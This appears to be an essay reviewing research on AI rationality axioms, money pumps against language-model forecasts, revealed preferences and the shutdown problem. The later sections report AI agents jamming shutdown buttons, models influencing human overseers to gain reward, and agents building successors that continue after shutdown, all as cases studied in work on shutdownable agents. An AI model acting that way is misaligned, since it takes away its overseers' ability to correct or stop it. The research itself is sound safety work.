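They also tested whether a model's answers could come from switching between several consistent rankings. Suppose a model judges X worse than Y 90% of the time, and Y worse than Z 90% of the time. If every answer came from some consistent ranking, the model would have to judge X worse than Z at least 80% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, its more frequent answers would still form a consistent ranking, but no mixture of consistent rankings could produce those percentages. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed this test.

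For each model and level of severity, the researchers compared the results with the options in two orders. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed which answers broke transitivity. In one case, the violation that Grok had ranked worst fell to sixth out of seven.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all levels of severity and both orders, four of the five models looked transitive and had similar rankings. But for three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the individual ones. Averaging can also hide a cycle. Suppose a model usually judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z. With one presentation order, it judges X worse than Z only 40% of the time, which creates a cycle. With the other order, it does so 80% of the time. The average is 60%, so the cycle disappears.

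Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, which may explain part of their low rate of cycles. Averaging is a reasonable way to find out what a model generally favours. But a user normally asks a question once, with the options in one order, so the average may not describe the advice the user gets.

Moral consistency was also limited in an earlier generation of models. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) asked 39 models five moral questions over 161 rounds, each with a different restricted list of possible answers. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of random sets of answers, compared with about two expected by chance. Some of the other models may have fallen short because a list left out the answer a consistent model would have chosen.

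### Betting against a language model

According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps and Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) that could exploit language models.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and, in another conversation, a 60% chance of no rain. By those figures, 0.60 is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells the model half of each bet for 0.30 each, collecting 0.60. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains.

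With more events, a program can search for the most profitable set of bets. If the model gives event i a probability pᵢ and the bettor stakes bᵢ on it, the guaranteed profit is

L(p) = max over b of the smallest possible value of Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ − pᵢ), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here Eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The limit on the stakes stops the bettor from increasing the profit just by betting more. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that such a profit is impossible if and only if the probabilities are consistent. L(p) also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent. In the rain example, changing both figures by 0.10 would make them add up to 100%, and the profit is also 0.10.

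In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this measure on forecasts from 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions, each in a separate conversation, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. Nobody traded with the models, so the profits only measure how inconsistent the forecasts were.

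In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would be slightly negative and a 38.33% chance that it would be slightly positive. It should therefore have given the two ranges together a 78.33% chance, but it gave them 81.67%. At these odds, a bettor could buy a third of a unit on each separate range, sell a third of a unit on the combined range, and make about 0.011 whatever the stock did.

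The average guaranteed profit per unit staked was 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. Mistral Small 3.2 was therefore about 100 times as exploitable, although the models' forecasts differed much less in accuracy.

Adding a summary of past returns to the question made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts more consistent, but adding a news headline or forecasting instructions made them less consistent. Irrelevant details could increase the bettor's profit tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also increased it, because they created more ways for the answers to conflict.

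*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the broader argument that systems that predict the next word are guaranteed to have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if this is right, the argument doesn't show how large the inconsistencies must be. An average profit of 0.002 is small, and other software could correct the forecasts before anyone bet on them. Because computation is limited, any physical mind will probably fall short of the ideal somewhere.

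### Andrews's proposal to penalize violations

Andrews suggests using representation theorems both to test models and to train them. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage are hard to use directly, because they concern every choice an agent could make. He relies instead on theorems that apply to a finite set of answers, and proposes tests for three kinds of answer. If a model passes one of these tests, no further test of the same answers can show that those answers break the relevant standard. If it fails, the size of the failure can serve as a penalty during training.

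For probabilities, the penalty is L(p), the profit that a bettor could guarantee.

The test for purchases comes from the economist Sydney Afriat, who worked out when someone's purchases fit a single utility function. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys two apples and four oranges. When apples cost $2 and oranges $1, it buys four apples and two oranges. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other. The score is the largest fraction of the budget at which this contradiction disappears. Here the score is 0.8, because the other basket would be out of reach on any smaller budget, and the penalty is the remaining 0.2.

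A test based on work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito examines beliefs and preferences together. The model divides its money between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. Suppose it buys more rain tickets than dry tickets when rain tickets cost twice as much. A cautious expected-utility maximizer would do this only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. If the model also buys more dry tickets when those cost twice as much, it would have to think dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, so no single set of beliefs explains both choices.

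The penalty depends on how uneven the purchases are. If the model buys six expensive tickets and three cheap ones each time, halving the larger number removes the contradiction, so the penalty is 0.5. If it bought six and five, the penalty would be about 0.17. Andrews says that nobody appears to have tried this test on a language model.

None of these tests needs a known correct answer or a human judge, so developers could easily generate new questions. They could also ask the same question in different words, and any contradiction would count against the model. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because we shouldn't expect answers given in different roles to agree.

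He stresses that the penalties can't replace other training, because a model with terrible goals or absurd beliefs can still pass the tests. A forecaster that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent. The standard could also be too strict. A preference for known odds violates it but may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty, and weaker tests allow it. Penalizing every departure from a single utility function would also tend to remove preferential gaps, even harmless ones.

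### Effects of training and assigned roles

Developers may not need to penalize inconsistent forecasts directly. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict real events, the models' forecasts became harder to exploit, even though the training didn't target consistency. Models with more consistent forecasts also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked the 15 models by consistency and by accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

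The rain example shows why training for accuracy should have this effect. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and add the squares. Lower scores are better. Forecasts of 60% for rain and 60% for no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather. Two forecasts of 50% score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The model can therefore improve its score by removing the inconsistency, without learning anything about the weather.

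This supports the claim that training pushes capable systems towards coherence, at least in their beliefs. The effect on preferences is less certain. Developers can check forecasts against the actual weather, but they have no similar test for whether a model should prefer a kayak or a horse, so they would have to decide which preferences to reward. This can work in a narrow area. Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained a model to show a chosen attitude to risk with high precision.

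Some training may make preferences less consistent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 were generally transitive, and that the only violations came from versions Meta had trained to chat and follow instructions. The ladder results seem to suggest the opposite, since the version of GLM-4.5 without this training passed only 10.1% of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues scored that version from its probabilities, so even a dip too small to change any answer could make it fail.

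Assigning a model a role can also make its choices less consistent. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that models passed the purchase test much less often when the prompt told them to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. A company that gives its assistant an expert persona might therefore make the assistant's choices less reliable.

Emotional roles had a smaller effect. Tak and colleagues assigned emotions to models by describing them in the prompt and by directly altering the model's internal activity. Both methods modestly reduced compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions reduced it more. So emotion seems to make a model's choices somewhat less consistent, as well as changing what it prefers. If a role brings its own contradictions, they will still appear when each role is tested separately.

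## What can be predicted about a mind that breaks the axioms

A single utility function predicts most of a language model's simple choices but fails many stricter tests. How much these failures matter to a forecaster depends on how much anyone could learn from knowing that a mind is coherent.

Coherent preferences would certainly make a mind easier to predict. A mind could in principle have a separate preference for each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes. If its preferences are complete and transitive, one ranking of the 500 outcomes determines them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over the same outcomes, but if the mind satisfies all four axioms, 500 numbers, one for each outcome, determine its preferences among those too. A forecaster can therefore use choices they have seen to predict ones they haven't. This fails when preferences are cyclic, as it did for the foraging animal.

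The forecaster must still get the numbers from somewhere, and the axioms don't supply them.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so his guess for either player's next move would be the best move he could find. Yet he can predict that the game will end in one of the huge number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to get there.

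The visitor can predict that the friend will reach the airport because the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. None of these facts is an axiom of rational choice. Kasparov could have cyclic preferences about pizza toppings and still beat Mr. G at chess, and a driver who sometimes takes a wrong turn will still reach the airport if he notices and corrects it. This kind of prediction requires a mind to be competent at pursuing one known goal, which it can be while breaking the axioms elsewhere.

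Even a system without a mind may have an outcome that is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Another objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. But someone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each point can work out where it will finish. A third reader argued that the same kind of information about Kasparov's individual moves wouldn't be enough to predict the result of a game without knowing that he is trying to win.

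The method is limited by how much we know about a mind's goals. Knowing that Kasparov wants to win at chess doesn't help much in predicting what he will do after the game, and we often don't know what an advanced AI's goal is.

### How little coherence rules out

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argues that we can't fill this gap by assuming that the AI is coherent. As AI Impacts also pointed out, any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Shah gives one that always works, where h is everything the agent has seen and done so far:

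U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets the full score at every step by doing exactly what it was going to do anyway. (There is one complication. If some other action would keep the agent running for longer, it could lose a point now and collect more later. To prevent this, the function can give zero for ever after the first departure.)

Shah's example is also a twitching robot. Suppose a random number generator drives its motors. The robot maximizes a function of this kind, but it does nothing to save itself if it breaks down. A second robot that wants to twitch as much as possible over the next century would protect its power supply and might collect spare parts. The two could look identical while nothing disrupts them. Both count as coherent over whole histories, so this kind of coherence doesn't help predict which robot will resist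 being unplugged.

Shah also asks what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would add in a world without uncertainty, where the AI knows exactly what each action will lead to. Independence and continuity concern gambles, so they would hardly matter, and only a consistent ranking of outcomes would remain. It would be very surprising if having a ranking were enough to show that an AI was dangerous, because the danger would have to come from what it ranked highly.

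A related critique is that no series of choices can prove that an agent's preferences are cyclic. An observer can explain away any apparent cycle by describing the outcomes in more detail. For example, an option offered on Monday and again on Tuesday can count as two different options, because the time and the alternatives have changed. One suggested remedy is to ask the agent whether it regards the two offers as the same option. That may work with people, but it requires the agent to report its own preferences accurately.

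Bales reaches a similar conclusion about his third premise, that we can predict what expected-utility maximizers will do. Harris, who summarized his argument, describes an AI that assigns zero utility to every outcome except the one it expects to get by acting as it does. This AI maximizes expected utility, but we couldn't tell which outcome it valued until it acted. We could try to guess an AI's utility function from how its developers trained it, but Bales suspects that our predictions would then come entirely from the assumptions about training and that expected utility theory would add nothing.

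This last step seems too strong. Suppose training has given us good reason to think that an AI values each life it saves equally. Expected utility theory then implies that it will prefer a 60% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, even if it never faced such a gamble in training. An AI with the same values and the kind of risk aversion that Buchak's theory allows might choose differently. So expected utility theory does help us predict what an AI will choose, but only once we know what the AI cares about.

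### Utility functions that exclude something

The obvious reply to Shah is to restrict the utility function. If it can depend only on the world's final state, not on how the world got there, much behaviour can't be explained as maximizing it. An agent that drives in a circle and returns with less fuel can't be maximizing a function of its location and fuel, because it could have stayed where it was and kept the fuel.

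This restriction can exclude too much. It would make Grace's traveller to Paris look wasteful, and it leaves out what happened earlier, which someone who keeps a promise may care about as well as how things turn out. So functions of final states are often too narrow to describe what an agent wants, while functions of whole histories are flexible enough to fit any behaviour.

Defenders of the coherence argument also reply that training would eliminate strange preferences over histories. A robot scored on its results will do badly if it wastes energy running in circles, even if someone could describe it as loving circles. This is a good reason to expect trained machines to care about results, and developers train many systems this way. But the reply depends on what training rewards, so anyone who makes it has accepted Shah's point that the axioms alone don't imply goal-directed behaviour.

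Another possibility is to allow only simple utility functions. Nobody could build a machine that stored a separate, arbitrary number for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of making 100 yes-or-no choices. A machine with an explicit utility function would need a much shorter function, and short functions tend to describe recognizable goals. But this restriction doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which is simple to build and has no explicit utility function.

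Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn the idea into a measurement. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. They compare how likely a policy is to arise in two ways: by picking a policy at random, or by picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. The measure is

G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy)

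Suppose there are ten situations with four possible actions in each. That gives 4¹⁰ policies, so picking one at random produces any particular policy about once in a million attempts. If picking a reward and then optimizing for it produces that policy once in a thousand attempts, G is about 1,000, and the policy looks much more like the work of something pursuing a goal than a random choice. A stricter version uses rewards that are close to zero in most situations, because an agent has to plan further ahead to reach a rare reward.

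Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. They found the best policy for half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a simple program to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in one state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed did so less often and could reach more states.

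They also tried the idea on Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They trained versions of it on mathematics problems, scoring each version on one token per text, ten tokens or all of them, as a rough equivalent of rare and frequent rewards. Using the versions' internal activity, a classifier could largely tell them apart, even on a second set of problems. This shows that the training left a detectable trace, but it is weak evidence that any version had a goal, because a model can be trained on rare feedback without planning ahead.

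### Why an agent took the tea

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a forecaster can't learn an agent's goal from its behaviour without further assumptions. The paper divides an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns this into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two parts produce together.

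A simple choice shows the problem. Someone offers an agent tea or coffee, and it takes the tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option it values most |
| It likes coffee and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the option it values least |
| It is built to take tea | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever it values |

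Offering the agent more drinks doesn't show which explanation is right. If it takes water instead of juice, we can again say that it likes water, that it likes juice and chooses badly, or that it is built to take water. All three explanations still fit even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. *Any* reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

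A machine that tries to help could fail badly because of this mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if nothing is known about the planner, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. This measure can't separate the tea lover from the bad chooser who likes coffee, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns one explanation into the other and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

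Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to the wrong one. Any full explanation has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Suppose that program has 10,000 characters. Adding the explanation "It is built to do this" takes only a few more. A realistic account of a human being would have to separate tastes from biases and say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account with such details might need 12,000 characters, so an observer who wanted the shortest explanation would reject it.

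The paper conjectures that the realistic account is longer, and supports this with informal arguments. The claim about minus signs is much more secure. Both claims depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they should hold in any reasonable language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

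An assumption about how values and choices are connected would help. If we assume that the agent usually does better than chance by its own values, we can reject the idea that it likes coffee. If we assume that its choices depend on its values, so that it would have taken coffee if it had preferred coffee, we can reject the idea that it was simply built to take tea. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and stress that we can't get them from observation alone. People make them about one another all the time, which is why we often agree about what someone wants. Dennett's assumption that a chess computer will choose a good move is another example.

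Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting as though he does. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated that he probably doesn't have the cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. These goals are opposites, but either would explain her call. If we could read the program behind her decision, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. We would still have to be sure that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represented that.

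This is more practical for software than for people. Researchers can already estimate a language model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. But those utilities came from the model's choices, so finding them inside the model doesn't show whether it chooses well by its own values.

Assuming that an agent satisfies the axioms and takes its best option means choosing a planner in advance. A mind that breaks the axioms needs a different planner, and how hard it is to find one depends on how the mind breaks them. If it follows Buchak's theory, an observer can in principle work out its attitude to risk along with its values. Researchers have also inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting. These methods work because the researchers decided beforehand what form the departure would take. If they assume that mistakes are random, but the agent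 actually makes the same mistake every time, they will conclude that it wanted the result.

### The costs behind a model's decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to infer language models' preferences in medical decisions. The models had to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how likely the condition was.

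They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Suppose a model thinks that there is a 20% chance of disease. Let a false alarm cost 1, a missed case 5 and a deferral 0.5. Diagnosing the disease has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, ruling it out costs 0.2 × 5 = 1, and deferring costs 0.5, so the model should defer. To allow for variation, the researchers assumed that a model chooses each action with probability

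P(action) = exp(−expected cost) / the sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three actions

Here the model would defer about 43% of the time. A program adjusts the costs until these probabilities match the actual decisions as closely as possible. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, such as how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues therefore make the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. They assume that the model acts on the probability it reports and tends to choose the option with the lower expected loss. To test this description, they calculated how often each model made the decision that would minimize its expected loss. They then repeated the calculation using the losses that the models stated when asked.

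| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred weights on missed cases and false alarms describe the models' decisions much better than the weights the models reported. The models often overstated how much more weight they gave to missed cases. Asking a model what it wants may therefore not settle the question.

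The figures for inferred costs warrant some caution. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and the program fitted this by assigning deferral a cost near zero. A model with a fixed habit of deferring would get a perfect score this way, just as an agent built to take tea looks like one that loves it. A high score is more informative when the model's decisions vary from case to case.

The researchers also ran a harder test, checking whether the inferred costs could predict the effect of a new prompt. When they told the models which costs to use, the decisions usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little, some too far and a minority the wrong way. They predicted the improvement by assuming that a model would fully adopt the new costs and keep its beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used costs inferred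 from decisions made after the new prompt, but a forecaster wouldn't have those decisions yet.

When the models were given the true probability of disease, those predicted to improve most tended to improve slightly less than the others (the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26). The prediction assumed that a model's beliefs and preferences are separate, but the prompt that supplied the probabilities also changed the inferred costs, and the models became less willing to defer. A utility function that describes a model well with one prompt may therefore predict its behaviour poorly with another.

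### What coherent agents with unknown goals would do

Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict something about an agent even when we know nothing about its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests how much of it follows from expected-utility maximization. Gallow first distinguishes between resources being useful to an agent and it being rational for the agent to pursue them, which people often conflate. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would be wrong to build up its resources first.

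Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. For every way the world could turn out, we independently draw a number that represents how much she wants it. If she has just two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena.

He does find three tendencies. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose two of her three options each guarantee an outcome, and the third is an even gamble between two other outcomes. The gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be extremely high than the value of a guaranteed outcome. If the numbers follow a bell curve, she will choose the gamble about 30% of the time and each guaranteed option about 35%.

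She also tends to keep her desires. If she changes them, she will later choose A, whereas keeping them lets her choose whichever of A and B she now prefers. She is therefore comparing one random number with the higher of two others, and in the simplest case she keeps her desires two times out of three.

Finally, she tends to choose options that leave her more choices later. If she sees ten different prizes on ten successive days and can take only one, she will take the first only if she likes it best of the ten. The chance of that is one in ten, so she will probably wait.

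These three tendencies do not amount to a drive for survival. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. All else equal, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. Her desires are also random, so they are as likely to favour death as life. Gallow concludes that the tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

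A lot depends on how Gallow describes outcomes. Sia can care about anything, including which action she takes, so she may dislike collecting resources. Gallow notes that many formal arguments for convergence use coarser outcomes that leave out such details. His choice is reasonable if we know nothing about what Sia wants. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and a system trained to produce results may care little about which actions lead to them.

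### Gaining resources without the axioms

Gallow assumes throughout that Sia maximizes expected utility. Some simple cases show what changes if an agent doesn't. In each case, the agent cares about results and has no objection to collecting resources.

A machine that makes paperclips and staples might have a preferential gap between them. One utility function counts each paperclip double, another counts each staple double, and the machine prefers one plan to another only if both functions rate it higher. If the machine has enough steel for ten items and someone offers it enough for twenty, it could double whatever mixture it had planned, and both functions would rate the doubled mixture higher. A machine that avoids plans it considers worse than others will therefore take the steel, so instrumental convergence doesn't require completeness in this case.

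The gap matters when getting the extra steel requires a sacrifice. Suppose the machine can get enough for fifteen items only by giving up its equipment for making staples. Fifteen paperclips score 30 by one utility function and 15 by the other, while ten staples score 10 and 20. The machine has no preference between these options and may choose either. If it had only one of the two functions, we could predict its choice.

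An agent with cyclic preferences is harder to predict. Suppose an agent lives in Lima and prefers Oslo to Lima, Lima to Cairo, and Cairo to Oslo. If it is offered a small grant to move to Oslo, it accepts. If it is instead offered a larger grant that requires it to move to either Oslo or Cairo, it refuses, because it foresees that it would choose Cairo, which it likes less than Lima. An agent that ranked all three cities and looked ahead would never accept the small grant and refuse the larger one, because the larger one also lets it move to Oslo.

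An agent with cyclic preferences can therefore turn down more resources if the cycle involves the things those resources would buy. The same agent would still pick up money in the street if it consistently preferred more money to less in every city. Cycles in matters that the resources don't affect wouldn't stop it from collecting those resources.

Breaking independence or continuity makes less difference when resources are free. Buchak's cautious agent and an agent that refuses to kill would both take the free steel, but they may differ from an expected-utility maximizer when gaining resources is risky. Suppose an agent has 10 units, each worth the same to it, and could try to seize more, with a 60% chance of ending up with 20 and a 40% chance of nothing. An expected-utility maximizer would try, since the average outcome is 12 units. A cautious agent that weights a probability p by r(p)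 = p² would value the attempt at only 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 units, so it would keep the 10 it has.

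## What departures from the axioms mean for correction and control

People may still be able to control an AI whose behavior they can't fully predict, if they can correct it, shut it down or influence it. Some departures from the axioms would make control harder, but researchers are trying to train AI systems to depart from the axioms in one way that is meant to make it easier.

### Why a useful agent cares about shutdown

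The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Researchers at MIRI looked for a formula for such an agent in 2015 and didn't find one. Thornley, who comments on the forum LessWrong as EJT, thinks they failed because they believed coherence arguments required complete preferences, and so considered only agents that had them.

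Complete preferences cause trouble because they put shutdown on the same scale as everything else. Suppose an agent values one plan at 3 and a better plan at 5. If it values shutdown at 3, it prefers the better plan to shutdown, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it values shutdown at 5, it prefers shutdown to the worse plan and may try to get the button pressed. Any value in between gives it both reasons. The agent could be indifferent between shutdown and both plans only if it were also indifferent between the plans, and an agent with no preference between them wouldn't be very useful.

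### Preferences only between futures of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, measured by the time until the agent shuts down. Such an agent may prefer ten coins to four if it shuts down at noon either way. But it has a preferential gap between a future that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening, meaning that it prefers neither, and adding a hundred coins to either doesn't create a preference.

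A real agent can rarely choose exactly when it will shut down, but it can often change the odds. Suppose an agent can collect four coins in the morning and six more in the afternoon if it is still running. There is a 50% chance that someone will shut it down at noon. The agent could pay one coin to jam the shutdown button, which would reduce that chance to 10%.

| Plan | Chance of shutdown at noon | Coins if it stops at noon | Coins if it runs until evening | Average |
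|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Jam the button | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximizes its expected number of coins will jam the button. Thornley proves that an agent with preferences only between same-length futures won't, provided that it meets some further conditions. It will follow a rule he calls Neutrality+, which applies when both plans leave some chance of every length:

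Choose X over Y if Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the utility the agent expects from X if its future has length l, and the sum covers all possible lengths. Leaving the button alone scores 4 + 10 = 14, and jamming it scores 3 + 9 = 12. Jamming costs the agent a coin however long it runs, and the agent doesn't count a longer run as making up for the loss.

The rule ignores the probability of each length, which can lead to poor decisions. Suppose the agent could spend one coin in the morning to gain three in the afternoon. That plan scores 3 + 12 = 15, so the agent prefers it to leaving things as they are. But if the chance of a noon shutdown is 90%, the plan reduces the average from 4.6 coins to 3.9. The designers could give the lengths different fixed weights, but those would suit some situations better than others.

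The rule also stops the agent only from giving something up to influence its shutdown. The agent would jam the shutdown button if doing so gained it a coin at every length. In the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, someone asked whether such an agent might build other agents to carry on its work after shutdown. The reply was that it might, if this helped enough at every length. But exact copies would also be neutral about shutdown, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

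Another idea is to keep the agent's preferences complete but make it believe that it can't affect the outcome. Thornley, writing as EJT, objected to a proposal like this, in which an agent believes it can't influence whether its plans pass a human check. The agent's other beliefs, if accurate, would imply that it can. It would then have to hold contradictory beliefs, work out the truth, or be wrong about something else in the world. Inconsistent beliefs would therefore be a much less stable safeguard than incomplete preferences.

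### Training agents to be neutral

To create the gap, the researchers have an agent play the same small game many times with no memory of earlier rounds. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i is

Reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could have collected at the length it chose, and λ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. Dividing by m means that the best short run earns as much as the best long one. The other factor penalizes repetition. With two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in both of the first two rounds gets 0.9 times the usual reward if it does so again in the third, and about 1.11 times if it switches. It can't remember what it chose, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

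In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) found that very simple agents could learn this in a small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In one grid, the agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4.

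The networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths and 0 means always choosing the same one. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about the same. Networks trained with ordinary rewards scored 0. The neutral networks were also better at collecting the coins available at their chosen length, scoring 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary ones. The ordinary networks had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral networks from fitting those grids too closely.

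The same team also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. Across 1,000 new questions, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. In a further test, models could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. Models with ordinary training did so 91% of the time, while the neutral ones did so 47% of the time.

A new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, published in June 2026, reports results for two larger models. The researchers trained the models on questions in which each option had a definite length, then tested them on 500 questions like the jammed-button example, in which using resources to delay shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length.

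| Measure | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer future | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

These results are encouraging because the models had never trained on questions about changing the odds, but the models are still far from never paying. An agent with a 30% chance of paying at each of ten independent opportunities would leave its shutdown alone all ten times in only about 3% of cases. Developers could nearly eliminate the payments by making a model always take its most likely option. But the model would then also stop choosing at random between lengths, and the researchers define a lack of preference as random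 choice.

As a side effect, the training also made the Llama model less likely to influence shutdown, even when influencing it would have improved the model's score at every length. This suggests the model had learned something cruder than the intended rule, although the change may sound safer.

### Objections to the shutdown proposal

The experiments end when the neutrality training ends, so we don't know whether the property would survive further training. There is reason to doubt that it would, because ordinary rewards taught the networks to choose the same length every time and could have the same effect on a network that started out neutral. The agent would have no reason to resist this change, since Thornley accepts that an agent with gaps in its preferences loses nothing by closing them. Developers could include neutrality training at every stage or do it last.

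Making an agent reliably neutral could also be as hard as giving it good values, in which case neutrality would be a poor backup. Thornley hopes it will be easier, because developers can observe the length of a run and reward it accurately, whereas a rule against manipulating shutdown depends on what people count as manipulation. The researchers plan to test this.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either the authorities will jail you or they won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent gets as many coins as it can for each possible run length but ignores that it could make a longer run more likely.

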